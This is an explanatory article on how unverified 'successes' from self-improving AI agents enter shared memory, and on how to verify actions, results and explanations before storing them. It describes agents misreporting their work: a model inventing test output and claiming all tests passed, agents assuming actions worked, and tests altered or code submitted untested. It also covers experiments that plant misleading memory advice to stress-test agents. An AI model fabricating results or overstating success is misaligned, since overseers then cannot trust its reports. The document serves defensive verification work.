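# Verifying claimed outcomes before self-improving agents store them in shared memory

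## How agents reuse stored experience, and where a false success enters

A self-improving agent is a language-model system that changes its later behaviour by storing and reusing its own results, usually without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). A language model alone only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding a harness, which consists of prompts, tools (such as a web browser or code interpreter), memory, and the control code that passes text between them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improvement methods by which part of the agent they change. Changing the harness, which the paper calls the scaffold, is usually faster and easier to reverse than retraining the model, but retraining produces more stable gains.

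Memory is one part of the harness that an agent can change as it works. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, deals with memory of this kind. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), reports the definition that Anthropic uses: knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps from one session to the next. That leaves out retraining, whatever the model picks up within a single conversation, and the summaries that let a long conversation continue in a fresh window. Such a memory can pay off. On the database questions of CL-Bench, a test of continual learning, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with a memory and 0.655 without one, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. (Anthropic was measuring its own models.)

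The gain depends on the stored results being right. This matters more in a shared memory, which several agents, or later runs of one agent, both write to and read from. Suppose an agent must add a new contact to a company's customer database. It opens the contact form, types a name and a phone number, presses Save and reports success, but the contact isn't in the database. This is a false success, meaning an attempt that an agent reports, or a memory holds, as successful although the required result did not occur. Researchers have measured a similar case.

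### From one attempt to the next

The loop starts when the agent attempts a task. As it works, the harness logs its trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations, such as opening a page, filling in fields, pressing a button and seeing the next screen. A verifier then judges the attempt. The verifier may be a test, a program that inspects the database, another model or a person.

Next, a model (often the same one) extracts whatever looks reusable from the trajectory and the verdict into a candidate record, such as "to add a contact, enter a name and a phone number and press Save". An admission gate then accepts the candidate into the memory or rejects it. Simple designs use the earlier verdict as the gate and store the record if the attempt passed. When another agent later gets a similar task, the harness searches the memory for matching entries and adds the record to that agent's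 prompt as advice.

In the contact form example, the error enters at the judging step. If the verifier reads only the agent's closing message, it passes the attempt, and the later steps then work as designed. The extraction accurately describes what the agent did, and the search finds the right entry for the new task. The later agent follows the advice, sees the same screen and reports the same success. The memory now holds two reports supporting a procedure that has never created a contact. Someone counting reports would take the second as confirmation of the first, though both were accepted without checking that the contact existed.

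### What a record can be

A record is one entry in the memory, and entries differ a good deal in form.

| Kind of record | Everyday example | What the failed contact form could leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The spare key is with the neighbour." | "Ana Ruiz is in the contact database." |
| Lesson | "Soak the beans overnight or they stay hard." | "A name and a phone number are enough to add a contact." |
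| Program | A spreadsheet macro that totals the month's expenses | A script that fills two fields, presses Save and returns "done" |
| Experiment result | "The back road took 25 minutes, the motorway 40." | "Short form: one attempt, one success." |
| Modified agent | An assistant with a new standing instruction to check the calendar before booking | A version of the agent that no longer looks at the contact list after saving, because the attempt "succeeded" without it |

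The last row is the most serious case because the modified agent has lost the behavior that would have exposed the mistake. A wrong fact misleads an agent about only one contact.

Current systems store most of these kinds of experience. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes PlugMem, a Microsoft research system that turns raw interaction histories into facts and reusable skills. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service has a related feature, procedural memory, which searches past activity for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps, and converts them into procedures. Microsoft reported an improvement of about 5 per cent on two agent benchmarks with the feature on.

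Google's Dream-RSI records the decisions an agent made while searching for solutions to a hard problem, along with their outcomes. It then tests new search strategies against the recording instead of running the agent again. Google reported up to 162 times fewer agent calls than one existing system needed. Dream-RSI saves these calls by not repeating the work, so a wrong outcome in the recording affects the score of every strategy whose replay passes through it, and no new run can reveal the error until Dream-RSI deploys the winning strategy.

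### Three claims inside "this worked"

An agent's report of success runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

- The action claim: the agent pressed Save.
- The result claim: the contact now exists.
- The explanation claim: the contact exists because of the steps in the lesson, and the same steps will create another one.

In the running example, the action claim is true but the result claim is false. The server may have rejected the phone number without the page showing an error, or the login may have expired.

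In a variation of this example, the click misses the button, but the contact is in the database because a colleague entered it that morning. The action claim is then false, but the result claim is true. An end-state check, which tests the state of the environment after the attempt regardless of what the agent reports, would find the contact and pass the attempt.

In another case, the agent presses Save and the contact appears, but only because the browser filled in a required "company" field with the value from the previous entry. The action and result are both correct, but the lesson "a name and a phone number are enough" fails the next morning in a clean browser. Designers who imitate existing systems worry least about this case and should worry more, since every check on the original attempt passes.

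The three claims need different evidence. An action log helps check whether the agent pressed the button, and a database query helps check whether the contact exists. Somebody has to repeat the task to test the explanation, preferably with the suspected cause changed.

The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes Outcomes, a feature of Anthropic's hosted agent platform. The developer writes a rubric with criteria such as whether a file has a price column with numerical values. A separate grader model checks the output against the rubric in its own context window, away from the agent's reasoning, and sends the work back for revision if it falls short (three times by default, twenty at most). A pass is decent evidence that the column exists, but no evidence of which of the agent's steps put it there.

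### Who judged success in earlier systems

The question of who judges a self-improving system's results is older than language models. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the outputs and removed unproductive rules by hand. The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, is at the opposite extreme. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the rewrite raises expected utility. This is the strictest possible admission test, but such proofs are rarely available for ordinary tasks such as filling in a form.

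Three systems of 2023 set the pattern for language-model agents. They are history now, and the models inside them are long superseded.

Reflexion came first, in March. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the work among an actor, an evaluator and a model that writes a short reflection after a failed attempt. The memory keeps the last one to three reflections for the next try. What counted as the evaluator varied with the task:

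- For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared the answer with the known one.
- For AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it was either a language model's judgement or a hand-written rule. The rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions.
- For programming, the agent could write its own unit tests.

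With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks, so a crude evaluator can work well where the simulator signals completion. Self-written tests are less reliable, because the same misreading of the task can end up in both the program and the test. Reflexion also stops retrying once the evaluator accepts an attempt, so after a false success the agent never writes a reflection on the mistake. Shinn and colleagues list reliance on the model's self-evaluation, or on heuristics, as a disadvantage and acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success. They also found an error like the contact-form one in the household tasks. In failed runs without reflection, the agent commonly acted as if it held an item it had never picked up, then continued for many steps.

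*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs and keeps the ones that work in a skill library. Hand-coding a success test for every new task was impractical, so a second instance of GPT-4 acted as a critic. It received the task and the agent's current state in the game, and judged whether the program had achieved the task. The program entered the library only if the critic passed it. If the program had not passed after four rounds of rewriting, the agent moved on to another task.

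The design is right to give the critic the state of the game, because a program's own messages are weak evidence of success. One program in the paper tries to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and its next line is the message "Acacia axe crafted." The interpreter threw an error at the crafting step, which exposed the mistake. If that step had failed silently, the program would have reported success, and only checking the inventory would have shown that the axe was missing. But the critic was still a language model reading a description, so it could make mistakes, and any program it wrongly approved would go into a library that later programs call.

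*ExpeL* (2023) moved the emphasis from single programs to general lessons. The system keeps a pool of successful and failed trajectories. A language model compares a success with a failure on the same task and revises a running list of insights. After working through the pairs, it revises the list again using batches of successes. This method depends on correct labels. If the "successful" trajectory in a pair is a false success, the model has to explain why one failed attempt went better than another, and it will probably produce an insight anyway.

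### What sharing adds

Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent, and tested it on four Minecraft tasks that neither agent had seen. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. The sample is tiny, but it shows that one agent can use what another has stored. AutoGPT would have received any faulty program in the library the same way.

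Commercial products now offer that route. Tencent's Team Memory, launched in August 2026, gives a team's agents a shared hub with four kinds of content: preferences and facts distilled from chat history, skills drawn from completed work, linked pages made from documents, and an index of the codebase. The hub is part of TencentDB Agent Memory. *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* (Open Source For You) dates that product's stable version 2.0.0 to 3 August, but *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) calls Team Memory itself a beta. New entries are private until someone shares them. Skills also go through review. In an example from AAP's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*, a developer's troubleshooting skill becomes available to other people and agents after review.

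Reviewing experience before sharing it is a sensible admission gate, but how much it catches depends on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who never opens the contact list has no reason to reject the instruction "enter a name and a phone number and press Save", even if the contact was never saved.

Kerner found that Tencent's documentation covers ownership, versions and status for each entry, but gives no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already read and reused, or for settling a contradiction between two agents' memories. Blake Murphy, a practitioner he quotes, warned that "a wrong fact written once now propagates to every teammate's agent". Another practitioner pointed out that the error reaches people who never saw the session that produced it. They lack the entry's provenance, meaning who wrote it, from which run and on what evidence. Bronsdon (2026),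 in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents which concluded that the field works more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or recovering it.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's study in which the original evidence was still available. Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had to cross a cave system from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it proceeded as though it had already crossed. In the run with the wrong note, Claude fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the next city. Anthropic then processed the same notes with "dreaming", an offline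 pass in which the model compares its notes with the word-for-word log of the session. This corrected the error, and in the run with the corrected note, Claude reached the city in just under two thousand steps.

This is one comparison in one game, so it illustrates the mechanism but measures very little. Still, the correction was possible only because the log was still available alongside the note. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers on Anthropic's platform can let dreaming change the memory automatically or review the changes first.

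Sharing can also lose true entries. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a contract-analysis task from the same study in which agents updating one table at the same time overwrote each other's work. They kept only 41 of 57 required facts, although no verifier had misjudged anything. A rebuilt version with one page per contract, which quoted the terms word for word, held all 57.

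### Three rates for describing a memory

Suppose agents submit ten candidate records in a day. Six are correct and four are false successes. The gate admits four of the correct records and one of the false successes.

The contamination rate is the share of records in the memory that are false. If the memory was empty that morning, the rate is now 1/5, or 20%. Admission precision is the share of admitted records that are correct, here 4/5, or 80%. It always equals one minus the contamination rate among those records. Admission recall is the share of correct candidates that the gate admits, here 4/6, or about 67%, because two correct records were left out.

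With no gate, precision would be 60% and recall 100%. A very strict gate that admitted only two records, both correct, would have 100% precision and 33% recall.

The contamination rate of the whole memory can differ from that of the day's intake. If the memory held 45 records, two of them false, and the day added five, one of them false, it now holds 50 with three false. Its rate is 6%, compared with 20% for the intake. The memory's rate can also rise on a day when the gate admits nothing, because a redesign of the contact form can make a correct record false.

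Precision depends on the agents as well as on the gate. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $r$ the admission recall, and $q$ the share of false candidates that slip through. The contamination rate among admitted records is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p\,r+(1-p)\,q}.$$

In the example, $p=0.6$, $r=2/3$ and $q=1/4$, so contamination among admitted records is 20%. If the agents' work gets harder and only three candidates in ten are correct, contamination rises to about 47%, even though the gate is unchanged.

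These rates don't measure how many later runs read a false record. The one false record among the five may concern a task that nobody repeats. But if it is the record about adding contacts, and half of the next day's tasks involve adding contacts, it could reach half of that day's runs.

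## What happens when unverified successes are stored

A few records of false success can fill a shared memory with copies unless later agents ignore them or correct records soon crowd them out. Both happen in experiments, but only under certain conditions.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents through long sequences of tasks under different rules for adding to memory. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack from features of network traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

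Each record pairs a past task with what the agent did. For a new task, the agent gets the closest matches as worked examples (one for AgentDriver, three or four for the others). Language models tend to continue the pattern of the examples they are given, and the closer an example is to the new task, the more of its answer can carry over unchanged. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, an effect they call experience-following. The effect strengthens as the memory grows, because a close match becomes more likely.

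The researchers compared four rules for what the agent stored. Under the fixed rule, the agent kept its starting examples and added nothing. Under add-everything, it stored every run. Under loose selection, a language model decided what to store. For strict selection, the researchers simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each output with the known right answer.

| Rule for adding records | AgentDriver, success | EHRAgent, accuracy | CIC-IoT Agent, accuracy |
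|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40.53% | 16.89% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 32.48% | 13.04% | 60.00% |
| Loose selection | 37.03% | 31.35% | 60.67% |
| Strict selection | 50.94% | 38.86% | 63.33% |

On AgentDriver, adding every run to memory led to a success rate eight points lower than adding nothing new. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the stored runs were failures by the study's own measure. The comparison between loose and strict selection shows the effect of record quality more clearly. The two memories were almost the same size, at 1,161 and 1,178 records, but their success rates were 14 points apart.

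The results were more mixed for the other two agents. Loose selection nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, so even a mediocre verifier can be well worth having, and adding everything barely affected CIC-IoT Agent. The strict-selection figures also overstate what any of the three agents would achieve in deployment, where there is no answer key to check against.

The correlation behind experience-following is weak evidence of copying on its own. Two similar road scenes usually call for similar driving, so the outputs would match to some extent even if the agent ignored its memory. A second version of the AgentDriver experiment addresses this by retrieving the same records for the same tasks but replacing the stored answers with the correct ones. Any gap between the two versions measures the harm from stored errors.

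A gap between each memory and its ground-truth version appeared at once under every rule. It widened over time under add-everything and loose selection, and narrowed under strict selection. After roughly 2,000 runs, the strict memory, which included the agent's own accepted outputs, overtook its ground-truth version, a result Xiong and colleagues call surprising. The test had only 2,000 cases, so it ended too soon after that to show whether the lead would last.

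With the answers corrected, the add-everything memory performed about as well as the loosely selected one, despite holding far more records. So the wrong answers did the damage, and the memory's size had little effect. Errors can also hurt performance without accumulating. When the researchers added noise to AgentDriver's starting examples and then froze the memory, performance still dropped sharply within 500 runs.

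Deleting bad records later still requires a good verifier. Xiong and colleagues tried a rule that deletes a record once the harness has retrieved it several times and the tasks it was used for have gone badly on average. With the strict verifier scoring those tasks, CIC-IoT Agent rose from 63.33% to 67.67% and EHRAgent from 38.89% to 42.65%. With the loose verifier, CIC-IoT Agent fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. A verifier that misjudges results will throw out useful records as well as admit bad ones.

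### A memory that only grows

The tasks in those experiments kept changing. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied an agent that keeps returning to the same question, using a minimal version of the loop. Earlier work had already named this loop the self-confirmation trap.

The company in the experiments, Baldrix Holdings, and its figure, 68.91 million, are invented, so no model can know or guess the right value and any answer has to come from the memory. The false version of the figure differs from the true one by a single digit. In the main experiment, the memory starts with ten records about the figure, nine of them false. At each step, the harness draws eight records at random and asks the model a plain question, without warning that some records may be wrong. It then adds the answer to the memory as a new record. A run lasts 150 steps, and the memory is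 append-only, so records are never removed.

This last rule puts a ceiling on how bad things can get. The one true record from the start stays forever, so if every later answer is false, the false share reaches

$$\frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of records in the whole memory. (The paper's introduction describes $n$ as the number of records retrieved per step. That looks like a slip, since the proof and the arithmetic both use the whole memory.) After 150 steps $n$ is 160, which gives a ceiling of 159/160, or 0.9938. The 1 in the formula is the single true record at the start. A memory that began with three would have a ceiling of $(n-3)/n$.

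Chen and colleagues ran this 220 times across five fairly small open-weight models. In 39 runs, the memory largely cleared itself of false entries and ended no more than about 31% false. In 173 runs, it ended at least 51% false, averaging 95%. Only 8 runs ended in between, and an average over all 220 would describe almost none of them.

Two runs of the same model, gemma-3-27b, show how little separates the outcomes. Both started with nine false records in ten, and in both the first draw contained seven false records out of eight. In one run the model answered with the true figure, and went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps. The memory ended 6.9% false. In the other run the first answer was false, as were nearly all the rest, and the memory finished at the ceiling. (The two runs used different invented topics, so the wording of the question may have played some part.)

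A memory can become mostly false even when few of its initial records are false. In a smaller test on one model, half of the 20 runs that began with one false record in ten ended with a mostly false memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs.

### The copy function

The model's contribution to this loop is its tendency to repeat what it reads. Chen and colleagues measure this with a copy function, $\gamma(\varphi)$, which is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction $\varphi$ of the retrieved records is false. For example, if four of eight retrieved records are false and the model answers falsely 30% of the time, then $\gamma(0.5)=0.3$.

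Now let $f$ be the false share of the whole memory. A random draw of $k$ records will contain more false ones on some steps and fewer on others, and averaging $\gamma$ over those draws gives the chance that the next answer is false, $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$. Before the write, the memory holds $nf$ false records out of $n$. Afterwards it holds, on average, $nf+\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ out of $n+1$. The expected change in the false share is therefore

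$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)-f}{n+1}.$$

The memory gets cleaner, on average, when the model errs less often than its own memory does.

A threshold follows from this. Suppose false records are rare, and the model answers correctly whenever it sees none of them. The chance that a draw of $k$ records includes a false one is then about $kf$. If the model copies a lone falsehood with probability $c$, the next answer is false with probability $kfc$. The false share grows if $kfc$ is greater than $f$, which means

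$$c>\frac{1}{k}.$$

With eight records per draw, a model that copies a lone falsehood more than one time in eight will slowly pollute a nearly clean memory. Drawing more records lowers the bar, because every false record gets more chances to be read. (A lone falsehood is presumably also easier to dismiss when more true records surround it, so a larger draw isn't necessarily worse.)

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts, the capitals of places listed in Wikidata. In 353 of 360 runs, the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would end above or below its starting point.

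The two extremes come from feedback. When more of the records drawn from memory are false, the model is more likely to give a false answer, which adds another false record. To check this, the researchers replaced the model with a biased coin that ignored the records, and more than a third of 300 runs then ended in the middle range that real models almost always avoid. When they instead simulated each model with its own measured copy function, the results came close to that model's real rate of ending mostly false. The function has to be measured on enough data, though. When measured on three topics, it predicted that gemma-3-27b would end with a mostly false memory in 8.5% of runs, but the real figure over 44 topics was 68%.

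The average drift doesn't predict which way a single run will go. When memories started at 90% false, four of the five models had a downward drift, so their memories should have become more accurate on average. Yet all four ended mostly false in at least two thirds of runs. In an early batch of 15 runs, the direction after the first few steps predicted 12 of the outcomes. Both extremes remain arithmetically possible until step 49, so the greater weight of each record in a small, new memory is not enough to explain this pattern. Chen and colleagues admit that they have no mechanism for why the direction is set so early.

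A mostly false memory still contains some correct records. In a separate test, models read memories that were 90% false and answered correctly between 12.5% and 23.4% of the time. Given eight separate draws, they produced the right answer at least once for 62.5% to 75% of the questions. A falling score therefore overstates how much correct information has been lost, and later repair is possible. This depends on the append-only rule, because a system that prunes old records can delete the last true one.

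### Trying to stop it

Chen and colleagues tried four interventions, and wrote down beforehand what would count as success for each.

They started with checks, in which the harness wrote the true figure into the memory at 15 of the 150 steps, regardless of what the model would have answered. Only the timing of the checks varied.

| When the 15 checks happened | Share of runs ending mostly false |
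|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 |
| Spread evenly | 0.33 |
| At the end | 0.40 |
| No checks | 0.47 |

These shares come from 15 runs each, so neighbouring rows differ by only one or two runs, but the order held in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule. A larger budget widened the gap. With 45 checks at the start, 7% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 47% when the 45 checks came at the end, the same share as with no checks.

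Early checks help more because of dilution. If nine of a memory's first ten records are false, adding 15 verified records lowers the false share from 90% to 36%, even before the model adds any answers of its own. Adding the same 15 to a memory of 145 records cuts the false share by less than a tenth of its value. After early checks, the model also reads a cleaner memory, so its own answers improve and dilute the false records further. A team with limited time for review should probably spend most of it in a memory's first days rather than wait for complaints.

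The next intervention was an agreement gate, which admitted a new answer only if it matched what most of the memory already held. The gate helped or did no harm in all five models when the memory was mostly clean. When the memory was mostly false, it drove the false share to 0.993 in every model, including those that sometimes recovered without a gate. Once most records are false, such a gate admits false answers and rejects corrections. A second report of the unsaved contact would pass the same way. Chen and colleagues note that some published gates treat agreement as one signal among several, and that they tested none of those.

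Labelling records by their provenance changed the outcome only when the label tracked whether the record was true. Labelling the records that the agent itself had written didn't reduce the share of runs that ended mostly false, because in this loop the agent's own records are about as accurate as its reading allows. The researchers also expected the benefit to rise smoothly as labels became more accurate, but it did not in any of the five models. A useful label would have to carry evidence, such as "a database query found the contact at 10:42", rather than just the name of the agent that wrote the record.

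The last intervention gave the model one extra slot containing its previous answer. This seemed to help when the memory started mostly clean, although the evidence was limited, and made no consistent difference when the memory started mostly false.

### How far the append-only result reaches

The experiments used invented facts, which makes them harsher than most real cases. When every record in the draw was false, models always repeated the false record about an invented fact, but they did so only 70% of the time for the real capitals they knew least well. Across the real facts, copying fell as familiarity grew, from 71% in the least familiar third to 41% in the most familiar. Prior knowledge therefore gives some protection for general facts but very little for a company's own data, which no model learned in training and which is the usual reason for giving agents a memory.

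The random draw matters even more. Real systems mostly rank records by similarity to the question, often with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. When Chen and colleagues switched to an embedding ranking, the share of runs ending mostly false fell from 0.533 to 0.033 in memories that started 10% false, and rose from 0.933 to 1.000 in memories that started 90% false. Ranking kept returning the same eight records at each step, so a memory that started mostly true or mostly false stayed that way. These figures come from two models with ten runs each, but they suggest that a ranked memory with a mostly correct start is much safer than the headline result implies, and that one with a bad start cannot recover without outside help.

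The study also had only one agent writing to the memory, and that agent asked about only one fact. The study is a single preprint, and outsiders can't yet check its code or advance predictions, which stay private until a venue accepts the paper. The one-fact design is still relevant to larger memories, because a separate loop could run for each topic. A shared memory could then have a contamination rate of 2% overall while nearly everything it holds about adding contacts is false.

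### Agents that ignore their lessons

The experiments described so far used worked examples and plain facts. Many systems store lessons instead, and there is good evidence that agents often give little attention to the content of those lessons.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw experience (full trajectories of successful runs) from condensed experience (the summaries and rules of thumb that a model distils from them). The researchers damaged one kind of experience at a time in four memory systems, including ExpeL. If the agent's results changed, it must have been relying on that kind of experience. The experiments covered 13 models and nine sets of tasks, from household chores to web browsing.

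On most tasks, agents did markedly worse when the researchers emptied the raw trajectories or swapped in ones from unrelated tasks. Scores mostly changed little when the researchers garbled key parts of the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant advice, or substituted strings of symbols such as "%$#&". Larger models did better overall but relied on the lessons no more than smaller ones did.

To test whether the trajectories were masking the lessons' effect, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing all the lessons lowered its scores on all four groups of tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing browsing agents. But garbled or meaningless lessons worked nearly as well as real ones, and occasionally better. Some of the benefit apparently comes from having a block of advice in the prompt, regardless of its content.

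A wrong lesson can't mislead an agent that doesn't use it, which looks reassuring for anyone worried about false successes. But a team that measures a gain after adding a lesson memory can't conclude from it that the lessons are true.

There are also two reasons to be less reassured. On question-answering tasks, neither kind of damage made much difference, probably because the models already knew enough to answer, so those tasks provide little evidence about memory either way. Lessons also sometimes misled agents, and Zhao and colleagues collected the cases in which an agent succeeded without its lessons and failed with them. Some agents drifted from the user's task towards the one described in the lesson. Others relied on assumptions about a page's layout without looking at the page. Others assumed too early that an action had worked and skipped the step that would have checked it. This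 last mistake accounted for half of such failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the map tasks. It was also the mistake in the contact form example, so a lesson from one false success can produce another even when the agent ignores most of the lesson's content.

### Agents that follow bad advice

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) found a much stronger effect from short written advice. They gave web-browsing agents memories written as dos and don'ts, some helpful and some plausible but wrong for the task. The wrong ones named real buttons and links on the same site, so an agent could follow them without hitting an error.

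On 77 WebArena tasks, the five models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases, as judged by a language model. On the tasks where they followed it, all five models' success rates fell to between 17% and 31%, so the stronger models lost more. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 49% of those tasks without a memory and on 23.5% with the wrong advice. Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest without a memory, went from 23.4% to 21.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

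The researchers had picked those 77 tasks because memory affected them, which could exaggerate the harm, so they built a second test, MemTrapBench, with 231 longer tasks and traps fixed in advance. Bad advice that stayed in view throughout the task lowered the four reported models' scores by between 9.5 and 26 percentage points. Good advice raised them by between 25 and 31 points, which shows that these agents were reading their memories.

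Three conditions made the harm worse:

- The agent could carry out the advice at once. When a tempting wrong option sat on the page beside the right one, bad advice cost between 24 and 44 points. When the advice named a label that wasn't on the page, the loss was between zero and 16 points, though most of the models had almost no successes to lose on those tasks.
- The task was long enough. On tasks of about three steps there was no consistent harm. It appeared at around seven steps and was still there at fifteen.
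- The advice stayed in view. For Qwen3.5-27B, seeing it at every step was significantly worse than seeing it only at the start.

Agents also rarely recovered from bad advice. In tests on the two Qwen models, only 7% to 15% of the runs that bad advice had changed later returned to the path the agent would have taken without a memory, compared with 27% to 42% of the runs that good advice had changed.

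Bad advice did a lot of harm in *The Compliance Trap*, whereas Zhao and colleagues could turn lessons into gibberish with almost no harm. The most likely reason is that agents can act on the bad advice, which reads well and points to a button that exists. Gibberish and off-topic advice give an agent nothing to do, so it falls back on its own judgement. This explanation remains a guess because neither study tested both kinds of damage on the same agents. False successes produce advice that agents can act on, such as "Enter a name and a phone number and press Save", which is clear and specific. However, the wrong advice in the experiments came from people and from another model, and researchers have yet to show the same harm from lessons that agents wrote after their own false successes. All of the evidence also comes from web browsing.

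Warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify before acting removed 17 of the 21 points of harm from bad advice, but also 11 of the 31 points gained from good advice. A better policy was to let the agent try without its memory first and show it the memory only if that attempt failed. With helpful memories, this matched or beat showing them every time. However, the policy requires a way to detect failed attempts, and a failure mistaken for a success would never trigger the second try.

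Even an accurate memory can make an agent perform worse. *REM* (2026) compares five coding agents that were given a document of stored experience while fixing software defects. The three weaker models gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points. The two strongest did worse in every condition with a memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from fixing 47.5% of defects to 39.4%. The pattern was the same when the agents were given the ideal document to rule out a search failure. Each model was run only once, so the individual figures are uncertain. A drop in performance after switching on a memory therefore doesn't prove that its records are false, and a team that responds by tightening its checks on what gets stored may be fixing the wrong problem.

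### Which records do the most damage

These results suggest that full trajectories are among the most important records to verify before storage. Agents rely on them heavily, and in the AgentDriver experiment, errors in stored trajectories carried over into new runs. A harness that stores whole runs as examples needs to check every one.

A vague lesson, such as "plan carefully and double-check the form", probably has little effect whether or not it is true. A false lesson is dangerous when it names a specific action that the agent can take immediately, on a task long enough for one mistake to matter. The same qualities make a correct lesson useful, and Zhao and colleagues recommend writing lessons that are more specific to the task. If designers follow that advice, agents will probably pay more attention to their lessons, and each false one will do more harm.

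A false fact in shared memory is most dangerous when the model has no knowledge of its own to check it against, and when several records repeat it. For example, a model has no prior knowledge of a customer's phone number, and a wrong number spreads to more records as soon as agents write down what they have just read.

The effect of storing faulty programs is less clear. EHRAgent's records contain code, but the agent reads it as an example and writes its own version, so it may not repeat a mistake. In a skill library like Voyager's, calling a stored program runs any mistake it contains exactly as written. None of these experiments measured that case, or the case of a modified agent, where the faulty change is already in effect when the task begins.

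## Checking that the reported action took place

The first claim to check before storing a record is that the agent did what it reported. The report itself is weak evidence of this, because a model can write it without performing the action.

When an agent uses a tool, the model writes a request, such as a command to run, in a fixed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. After fifty such exchanges, the conversation holds fifty examples of a request followed by a result. Language models continue patterns, so a model sometimes writes the next request as ordinary text, which the harness doesn't run, and then makes up the result.

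*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model reporting test results without having called any tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was fixing a fault in Django, a framework for building websites. It wrote out a test command, the usual opening lines of Django's test program, a list of tests marked "ok" and a total running time of 0.001 seconds. It then said that all six tests had passed, described what each one covered, and explained the implausible speed by saying that the tests only simulated the database program. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when the conversation had grown very long, and they describe it as a tendency without giving a rate.

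A judge who reads only this text has almost nothing to go on, since a real test run would look much the same.

### Evidence the agent does not write

The remedy is to collect evidence from outside the model. Four kinds of evidence bear on a claim such as "I ran the tests and they pass", and each settles a different part of it.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log of tool calls | The agent issued this command at this time, and the terminal returned this output | Whether the command ran the right tests, and whether the tests were any good |
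| Exit code | The program whose code the harness recorded ended without reporting a failure | Whether it ran any tests at all |
| File hashes | The test files are unchanged, and the code that passed is the code the agent handed in | Whether the tests cover what the task asked for |
| A read of the resulting state | The finished program now does the particular thing that somebody looked for | Who or what brought that about, and everything nobody looked for |

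The harness has to write the log as it runs each command. A transcript of the conversation isn't enough, because it can contain imitated tool calls alongside real ones. The log also records the order of events, which exposes the common problem of an agent making one last small change after its tests pass and submitting the new code untested.

A program returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and by convention zero means success. An agent can easily record the wrong program's exit code. If it sends the test output through a second program to shorten it, many command-line shells return the second program's exit code by default, so a failed test run can be recorded as a success.

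A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different string. The harness can hash the test files before the agent starts and again at the end. If the strings differ, the agent or something else changed the tests, and a passing result is much weaker evidence that the code works. Hashing the program's code when the tests run and again at hand-in shows whether the submitted code is the code that was tested.

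A trace printed by Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, shows two of these at work. An agent had to complete a mathematical proof in Coq, a language in which a compiler checks every step. It rewrote the proof, ran the compiler and listed the files. The compiler rejected line 13, and the listing showed no compiled file. The agent corrected that step and compiled again, this time printing the exit code immediately after the compiler finished. The code was zero and the compiled file now existed. This is good evidence of a valid proof. It still leaves open what the proof proves, because the agent had overwritten the whole file, including the statement of the theorem. A compiler would have accepted a valid proof of an easier theorem just as readily. (In this case the official test passed too.)

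*OSWorld-Pro* points out that the usual tests of computer-using agents look only at the final state and ignore how the agent reached it. Such a test can pass even if the agent never took the action, as in the earlier example of a colleague who had already entered the contact. Checking the log as well catches these cases, and the state check covers what the log can't show.

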